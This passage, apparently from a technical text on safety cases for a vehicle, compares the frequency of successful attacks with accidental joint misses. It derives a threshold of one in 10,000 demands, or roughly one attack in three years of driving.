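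The method produces no single figure for total risk, so a regulator whose target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour can't add claim 6 to claim 1. But the developer can say how frequent successful attacks would have to be to matter more than accidents. If accidental joint misses occur on at most one in 10,000 demands, successful attacks would outnumber them once they occurred on more than one in 10,000. For a car that meets ten obstacles a day, that is one successful attack in about three years of driving. People who disagree about the probability of an attack may still agree on whether it exceeds that threshold.
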